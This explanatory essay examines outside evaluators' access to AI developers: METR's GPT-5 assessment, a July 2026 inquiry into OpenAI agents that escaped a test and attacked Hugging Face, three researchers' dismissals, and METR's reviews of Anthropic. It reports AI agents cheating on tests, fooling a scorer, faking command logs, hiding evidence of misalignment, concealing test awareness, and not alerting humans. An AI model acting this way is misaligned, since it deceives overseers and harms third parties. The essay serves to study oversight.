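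METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, mislead them strategically about its abilities, or copy itself and operate beyond human control. These conclusions depended on facts about the model's training and OpenAI's internal results that no amount of prompting could establish. METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's system card summarises three assumptions behind METR's assessment, with examples of the company's answers:

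- Training had not made the results misleading. OpenAI stated that relevant abilities had not been artificially suppressed and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- GPT-5 was not a sudden leap in the ability to sandbag or to sabotage research. OpenAI stated that the abilities METR had measured fitted the trend for the computing power used, and that it knew no particular reason to think the model's reasoning harder to monitor than METR would assume.
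- METR's results agreed with OpenAI's own evidence. OpenAI stated that it knew of nothing that would directly contradict METR's main results, and of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the model's performance.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says these answers increased its confidence that the test results were not misleading. They deserve some weight because a false answer to a specific question is a lie, not just an omission. The answers also gave METR a reason to believe that its tests had not missed an internal method for getting much better performance from the model.

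But METR had to take these attestations on trust. The answer about contradictory evidence also depends on whom OpenAI consulted, since the person answering could be unaware of evidence that another team had. Outsiders cannot study the checklist's exact wording. Sato, a METR employee, said METR had redacted it and further details from the public report, along with some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, but readers cannot check this.

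METR also pointed out that its evaluation came after the best time to act on some of the risks it was assessing, because OpenAI could use GPT-5 internally, and thieves could have stolen it, before METR received access. It therefore favoured assessing models before or during training, or drawing conclusions with enough margin to hold after the model's next improvement.

### Access levels and the case for seeing inside

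Reports of outside testing often don't make clear what the evaluators could do. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels so that companies and evaluators can describe this consistently. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, chain of thought, helpful-only versions, option to switch off filters | Statements about internal test results, topics covered in training, system prompt, list of safeguards and their performance | At least 20 business days |
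| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model selects its words, safety filters' responses | Detailed test methods, settings and tools used with the model | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | The model's internal activity, custom training methods, direct testing of safety filters | Full internal reports and transcripts, contents of training data, rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days |

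They consider AL1 suitable for minor updates and low-risk models, and believe companies could clearly provide AL2 today. Even AL1 would give many evaluators more than they have had, if only because of the 20 days. But at AL1 a developer may describe its internal results in bare statements like those OpenAI gave METR. At AL3 the evaluator can read the actual reports. No level includes staff interviews or records of launch decisions.

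Apollo Research argues that evaluators now need some of the access in AL3, because a model may suspect a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's activations, the numerical signals inside a model as it produces an answer. It found signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned such awareness in 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the signals associated with test awareness in related experiments, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Outside evaluators who can only prompt the model cannot repeat this work.

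Apollo Research wants evaluators to receive activations, raw reasoning, fine-tuning access and model versions with fewer safeguards. If a company can suppress a model's awareness of being tested in its own evaluations, outsiders should be able to do so too. Apollo also proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the company's internal evaluators had, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works equally well. As an evaluator, Apollo would benefit from these changes, but the equivalent-access rule is a good one. Like Facebook's promise to give the Oversight Board wider context, it would spare outsiders from guessing what to ask for.

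### Why developers restrict access

Developers have reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. Someone with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack, and someone who has studied the safety filters knows how to get round them. Charnock and colleagues also warn that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Early access also creates commercial risks, because an evaluator could leak a release date or an embarrassing example of misbehaviour.

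Giving evaluators access also takes work. Anthropic said its early collaboration with METR required "significant science and engineering support". AI Lab Watch accepted that deep access might be hard to provide, but did not understand why it would be hard to simply let evaluators send prompts to a model, with or without its safety training. Longer evaluations take more staff time and may delay a release. They also make it more likely that the developer will change the model before launch, in which case the evaluators will have tested an outdated version.

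Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems. Companies could keep the model on their own servers while outsiders run approved tools on it, issue temporary accounts, log what evaluators do and appoint one employee to deal with them. Some technical protections still need work. Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments, could allow deep inspection without revealing the model, but they require all parties to be online at once. Neither the problems nor the unfinished protections are a reason to give an evaluator only a week.

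### More access in 2026

METR had more access and information when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) reports that it received the model's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version of the model as well as the final one, and updated answers to questions about the company's main safety claims. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

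This still did not produce a reliable measurement. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. For example, it extracted hidden information about the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of others partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared.

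METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Both sides understood informally that this review was meant to check for confidential material, and METR says it did not change any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, although it called the arrangement "an excellent step forward".

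METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed the model's misbehaviour and reported it. METR would worry more if a future model seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It said evaluators cannot tell through traditional pre-release testing whether this has happened, since they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

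## The Hugging Face inquiry and the dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws. Hundreds of these agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion first and said it suspected an AI agent. On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Eight days later OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. Most of the evidence was on OpenAI's computers, so the investigators depended on the company to find it and hand it over.

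### Seven questions and eighteen days

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the inquiry's report, gives the terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra took part for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, joined as a METR contractor. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

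The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged them to misbehave. The first six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

Several other questions from METR's proposal were out of scope, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators could report what the agents had done, but they could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, or the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs, so they could not report how well its managers had supervised the agents.

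OpenAI also set the period the inquiry covered, from 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to an internal software store on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The investigators' own evidence supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. The inquiry did not cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards since May or their continued compromise of OpenAI's systems after 13 July, both of which OpenAI had already reported at Black Hat, a security conference.

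Blumenthal (2026), a United States senator, raised this in a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September. He cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only a single week. The formal period was longer, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators read did date from 7 July or later. Blumenthal also cited other researchers, who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had apparently used the site for weeks. METR and Redwood could not have pursued that lead even with complete records of the Hugging Face attack, because the wider pattern was out of scope.

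OpenAI's staff had disagreed about how much access to allow. According to a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by Hindustan Times (*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*), Mia Glaese, the vice president responsible for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, objected internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak its main technical contact for the investigators.

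METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But OpenAI's original plan allowed only two days on site.

### How two days became six

The investigators arrived on the evening of 29 July. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they relied on employees to supply data. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts it had selected, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from a message board the agents had improvised. When the investigators asked for more, OpenAI provided about 200 more selected transcripts and a fuller copy of the board, with 1.2 million entries, which reached them late on the final day. In their first draft, the investigators warned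 that they could not draw confident conclusions.

On 3 August they sent OpenAI a list of the data they would need to be sure of seeing everything relevant. They offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying that collecting the rest would take substantial extra time, and invited them back for 5 and 6 August to explain how it had assembled the existing data. They then learned that OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion.

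They also checked that selection by drawing 100 messages at random from the board, identifying 15 that concerned the attack, and looking for the agents that had written them. Only three of the 15 appeared in their transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated the search with about 300 attack messages and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated that the investigators had roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

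OpenAI then invited the investigators back again. On 15 and 16 August they received 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the earlier set. OpenAI had chosen the 1,196 by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that produced them. They concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

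The message board thus served as the register that the overseer in the 200-document example lacked. It was not wholly independent, since OpenAI supplied the copy and the agents had tried to delete some entries, but the investigators thought significant alteration unlikely. Few inquiries will have a record as useful as these 70,000 messages and files, since managers can discuss a launch in person without writing anything down.

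OpenAI deserves credit for confirming, with a larger sample than the investigators had used, that its own selection was inadequate, for then supplying a better one, and for letting nine of its researchers talk to the investigators in some depth. But the second and third visits were by invitation, and the investigators had no right to insist on them. They also could not question the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had shut that model down and barred its own researchers from using it too.

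### Too much to read

The final collection held about 1,300 transcripts, and many ran to several million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. Suppose that each had only two million, or roughly 1.5 million words. A person who read 300 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need

1,300 × 1,500,000 ÷ (300 × 60 × 2,000) ≈ 54 years.

The investigators had only six days on site, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched the transcripts, classified what they found and picked out passages for people to check. OpenAI let the investigators use the model at ten times the original speed, which suggests that it was not trying to overwhelm them with material. But the agents' analysis ran to well over a thousand pages and was itself hard to check.

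Wijk and colleagues bluntly criticized the quality of the analysis agents' work. One agent missed a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying. Greenblatt later wrote, as Mother Jones reported, that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

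GPT-5.6 Sol, whose analysis the investigators used, had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying in its analysis but were not confident they would have noticed. They believed a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. They also said they could not have done a comparable investigation in the same time without AI help.

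The large counts in the report are probably its most reliable results, because the investigators could check them against the board. Claims that something did not happen are weaker. For example, the AI searches found little sign that agents wanted to deceive humans, but they could easily have missed a few serious cases.

### What the public learned, and what OpenAI removed

OpenAI had already made some of the story public when it described the message board at Black Hat. Its own technical report, published on the same day as the outside one, said that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis, so it is unclear exactly what OpenAI would have published on its own.

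The outside report gave the public a detailed account from people who did not work for the company. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, and less to steal the answers. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. A search found between three and six agents that had thought of alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

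The report also disclosed that about 7% of the transcripts contained false records, because agents had found ways to make it look as if they had run a different command. The examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but false records matter to any overseer who relies on such logs. The investigators discovered them only on their third visit, after an earlier AI search for deception had missed them. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the report would not have included this finding.

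OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed context about how the main model was trained and used, some figures, and part of a method for estimating missing data. The published report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Such a statement is useful because readers can learn whether the investigators object to the redactions, even when they can't learn what was removed.

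OpenAI also commented on successive drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They stood by their substantive claims, but wrote that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their judgement calls. This unusually candid admission shows that an overseer who depends on invitations has a reason to be polite to developers.

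### The dismissals

On 1 September the technology publication *The Information* reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI considers the internal design of its models one of its most valuable secrets, and within weeks it opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff questioned several employees, including Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones.

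Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had also pressed for an agreement among AI companies not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, had signed a letter that summer calling for slower AI development. The security staff found that some of the three had exchanged messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and set them to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) says the *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

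The three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies on 8 October, and OpenAI replied the next day. Neither side disputes that Korbak's job included talking to METR, or that he and Balesni used Signal, which OpenAI had not approved. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers mishandled sensitive information and why OpenAI dismissed them.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces the full statement, in which OpenAI's research leaders refer to a significant breach of trust that went beyond the matters in the researchers' letter. They say OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, forgives good-faith mistakes, and had championed these three in particular. They also agree with the letter that companies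 should preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling extended beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

The researchers deny leaking anything to *The Information* or sharing company secrets with any outsider. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. He considers disappearing messages a basic security precaution. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from a proposal before sending it to Greenblatt. According to the letter, as reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of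 trust’*, he also kept his managers informed and had support from executives and board members.

Wang, by contrast, says that OpenAI dismissed her for getting into an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove it but nobody did. She then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

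Some of these statements can be true together, because a company can authorise a conversation but forbid the app used for it, and an employee can break that rule without revealing a secret. The letter says that OpenAI was developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak believed he was acting within them. OpenAI calls the policies clear. Its spokeswoman said that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals, but OpenAI has not named the others.

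OpenAI has not published the relevant policies, the findings of its investigation, or any description of the information it says the three mishandled. It generally keeps employment matters private, and a detailed explanation might expose the secret it was trying to protect. The researchers have published their letter but no written authorisation for the contacts in question. Balesni says OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to *The Information*. Any messages that have disappeared are unavailable as evidence for or against the researchers. Outsiders cannot tell from the public evidence whether the dismissals were retaliation.

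### Fear of talking to outsiders

Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The letter contains a similar claim and attributes the fear to how OpenAI had discussed the dismissals inside and outside the company. Wang warned that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. This evidence comes from three people in a dispute with their former employer, and no current employee has confirmed it by name. That lack of confirmation proves little either way, because frightened employees would be unlikely to speak on the record.

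OpenAI's main evidence against the claim is that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. Its leaders also describe internal debates about safety as frequent and often highly critical. But an employee may feel free to argue with a manager and still hesitate to answer an evaluator's question. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. It did not, and later named METR as one of four outside assessors, though Mother Jones criticised the limits on the assessors' access.

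The dismissals could plausibly deter other employees from talking to METR even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. Employees know that the company dismissed the man whose job was to talk to METR, and that he says the reason was how he did it. They do not know which message or disclosure OpenAI objected to, so a cautious employee will avoid much of the contact that the rules allow. Korbak has asked AI companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would help honest employees on either side of this dispute and protect trade secrets better than leaving people to guess.

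The Hugging Face inquiry depended on such contact. METR and Redwood had to learn from OpenAI's staff how the company had chosen the transcripts before they could judge what was missing. An insider who understands both the logs and the investigators' purpose can tell them that a broader search is possible, or that a dataset leaves out the most important days. Korbak was well placed to do this, and he had argued for wider access before the inquiry began.

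His dismissal came five weeks after the report appeared, so it did not affect that inquiry, but it weakens the next one. Even if OpenAI supplies every transcript it has promised and respects every agreed limit on redaction, enforcing its confidentiality rules may have removed the person who would have known what else to request. That would be true even if OpenAI had a good reason to dismiss him. The inquiry's terms covered questions, dates and redactions, but gave METR no say in who remained at OpenAI to answer its questions.

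## METR's reviews of Anthropic under three sets of terms

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. He also committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call for a slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

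A month later, evaluators and companies were still arguing about the terms. In the week of 12 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that the findings would leak trade secrets. Someone familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had access to its systems much like its own staff's, and that it could not veto their findings.

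In two other projects, METR was already reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report and studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. All three arrangements involve the same evaluator and company in the same few months, so most of the differences between them come from their terms.

| | Review of the misalignment section | Assessment of research acceleration | Embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|
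| Date | Published 20 October | Published 5 November | Announced 15 October |
| Access | Apparently one document | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, about 15 interviews | Company laptops, office space, systems like those open to Anthropic's risk staff |
| Duration | Appeared about ten weeks after the risk report | 12 August to 29 October | Under way by 15 October |
| Veto | Anthropic apparently had one | None over METR's overall conclusions | None over findings on risks, incidents and practices |
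| Redaction | Anthropic apparently made none | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | Set categories only, and METR may criticise redactions publicly |
| Result | An outside review of a "low" risk rating | Progress at about twice the earlier rate, with most of the best evidence removed | Nothing on METR's list of publications by 23 November |

### Reading one document

Anthropic assesses how dangerous its models are in its risk reports. The 186-page August report covers February to July 2026. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, had the authority to request an outside review of the report but had not done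 so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* on the blog thezvi.

METR apparently based its review of the misalignment section on that document alone. Anthropic seems to have been able to veto publication, but to have removed nothing. A review without redactions is less reassuring if the developer could have blocked it, because readers see only the reviews that the developer allowed. There is no sign that Anthropic blocked any, but an evaluator that knows about a veto may soften its criticism in advance, so the developer never has to use it.

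A careful reader can still find a lot wrong with a report from its text alone. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. METR also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

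A fact that the company left out is much harder to find. Outsiders can try to infer it from other figures. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried this in July. Anthropic had disclosed that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa put this figure into standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. But he had to assume that the new code was as good as the old and no more verbose. Others at METR disagreed with him, and Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had.

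Kwa's estimate concerns how much a researcher gets done. Even if it is right, models could improve more slowly than the estimate suggests, for example if the extra work mostly yields less important results or if experiments have to wait for computing power. An outsider would need Anthropic's internal records to find out.

### Eleven weeks with internal data

METR got many of those records for its second project. It could see test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for training in different areas, and historical data on how efficiently Anthropic trained its models. It also received figures for staffing and spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and met frequently with two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considered the best informed at the company about measuring the acceleration.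 METR described this access as "unprecedented", as quoted in the thezvi blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The interviews had a wide but predefined scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR therefore did not see everything even before the redactions. It at least knows about these refusals, because it had asked for the information.

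METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

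The unreleased models made a difference to this result. Anthropic had finished training one in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for a released model, Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. The internal scores, which only people given access by Anthropic could use, rule out the argument that there had been a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at the public models could still argue this.

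METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it called this figure very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez writes that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

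CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants, and that METR found AI could not yet on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because a faster individual does not make the whole company equally faster. This was sensible, particularly after METR had criticised Anthropic's earlier survey.

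The estimate could be too high or too low. The index concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate improvement in messier work. Anthropic's progress in 2023–2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But some growth rates had recently risen further, and automating more research could speed up progress again. METR's team disagreed about parts of the evidence, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

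### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic has made promises that depend on the size of the speed-up. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, includes a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains that by then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast.

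METR checked this claim in a separate review, also published on 5 November, using the public report, a private version of it and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR reportedly also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though the company had judged that they had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had not been on the acceleration project, wrote after reading its report that the threshold seemed to have been crossed.

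A rough calculation shows why people could disagree. Take the earlier rate of progress as 1. If the rate is now 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone would have brought it to

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8.

The same calculation gives 1.24 with METR's low figure of 1.3, and 2.6 with its high figure of 3. METR's central estimate exactly meets the threshold if the whole increase counts towards the doubling, but falls slightly short if only AI's contribution counts. A modest change to the 80% figure could change the answer, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure.

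Anthropic soon changed its position. While preparing to sell shares to the public, it warned in a 2 November filing with the American securities regulator that it might be approaching the threshold. In the 10 November version, it treated the threshold as reached, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays a Gizmodo story. The policy also applies when the company expects AI to double the pace, so Anthropic did not necessarily concede that this had already happened.

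METR's findings appeared between the two versions and may have influenced the change, but Anthropic had held the underlying data all along and was also answering to investors, whom it could not safely mislead. The public correction came almost three months after the August report. In the meantime, Anthropic had finished training at least one more model, and probably two.

### What Anthropic removed

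METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Under the agreement, METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

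METR used that second right to publish a table of important evidence. According to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the table lists what METR could and could not discuss given the redactions. METR says the table and explanations elsewhere in the text together account for every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some descriptions are vague because clear ones would reveal the redacted information.

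The table gives readers a partial version of the register in the 200-document example. They can learn what kinds of evidence METR relied on and Anthropic withheld, so a regulator or journalist knows what to ask for. But they can't judge whether the evidence was strong or whether METR interpreted it correctly.

Readers can check some of the rest by testing Anthropic's released models, comparing METR's figure with the company's earlier 1.7, and looking for weaknesses in the index. They cannot run the three newest models or examine most of the case for the 80%. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning shortages of computing power, data or new ideas that might slow progress. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said that it was not confident in its assessment and that its understanding had changed several times as it received more detail.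 Because of the redaction, readers cannot see what prompted those changes.

METR admitted that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It said its report did not achieve the transparency about evidence that Cotra had urged evaluators to aim for. It also said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. This ambiguity makes the redactions a more serious problem, because a second group of experts could reasonably reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. A trustworthy summary might have been enough if the evidence had clearly supported one conclusion.

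METR was able to give readers much more assurance in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR could not make the same statement in November.

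### McCandlish's defence

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded to METR's report on the day it appeared. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He said METR had reached its conclusions completely independently and that many of them matched his own. He also accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check.

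But he thought Anthropic had made the right decision. An exact account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He said the company was still assessing this trade-off.

The roadmap argument is serious, because a safety report that taught every laboratory how to double its pace would defeat its purpose. The argument also means that readers can't assume the worst about whatever is missing, the way Grossman's customers could about an unlabelled box of apples, because Anthropic would want to hide a useful method whether the risks were large or small.

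But Anthropic decides what counts as a roadmap. It has both commercial and safety reasons to make the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. The safety argument is also much stronger against publication than against confidential reading. Thezvi suggests that Congress should seek the full report and subpoena Anthropic, following a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper. Congress cannot guarantee secrecy, but a few officials with security training, or a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality terms as METR, could check the reasoning without revealing it to competitors.

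McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress, including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. The filing of 10 November answered the threshold question, at least in outline. Outsiders would learn more from the evidence behind the 80%, or from a reasoned explanation of why Anthropic cannot release it.

### Access like an employee's

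McCandlish also said that the acceleration project had begun well before Amodei's commitment and was separate from it. The six embedded evaluators work under better terms. Anthropic gives them laptops and office space and encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The company compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in the largest banks.

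The encouragement to share may matter as much as the laptops. Tomek Korbak and OpenAI later disagreed about how he was allowed to talk to METR. An Anthropic employee wondering whether to mention a worry to an evaluator at least knows in advance that the company generally encourages it. It is still unclear how far that protects someone who shares a fact that a manager later considers too sensitive. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers generally allow private interviews with staff.

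Three kinds of information remain off limits: customer data, because customers have not agreed to let METR read their conversations; legally privileged material, because companies need candid advice from their lawyers; and model architecture, meaning a model's internal design, because a competitor could copy it. METR also disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believed that they had reached nothing sensitive, but the incident gives a developer some reason to be careful about what it shares.

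Each exclusion can also hide something an overseer needs. If a customer has used Claude in an attack, much of the evidence will be in that customer's conversations. Lawyers may advise on whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether the company has to report an incident. Privilege generally protects the advice and not the underlying facts, but Anthropic will normally be the first to decide which documents qualify. The architecture exclusion is probably the most important, because a model's design can affect whether people can read its reasoning, which was Mikita Balesni's worry at OpenAI. An evaluator who cannot ask about the design will have to infer the answer from the model's behaviour or from what colleagues are willing to say.

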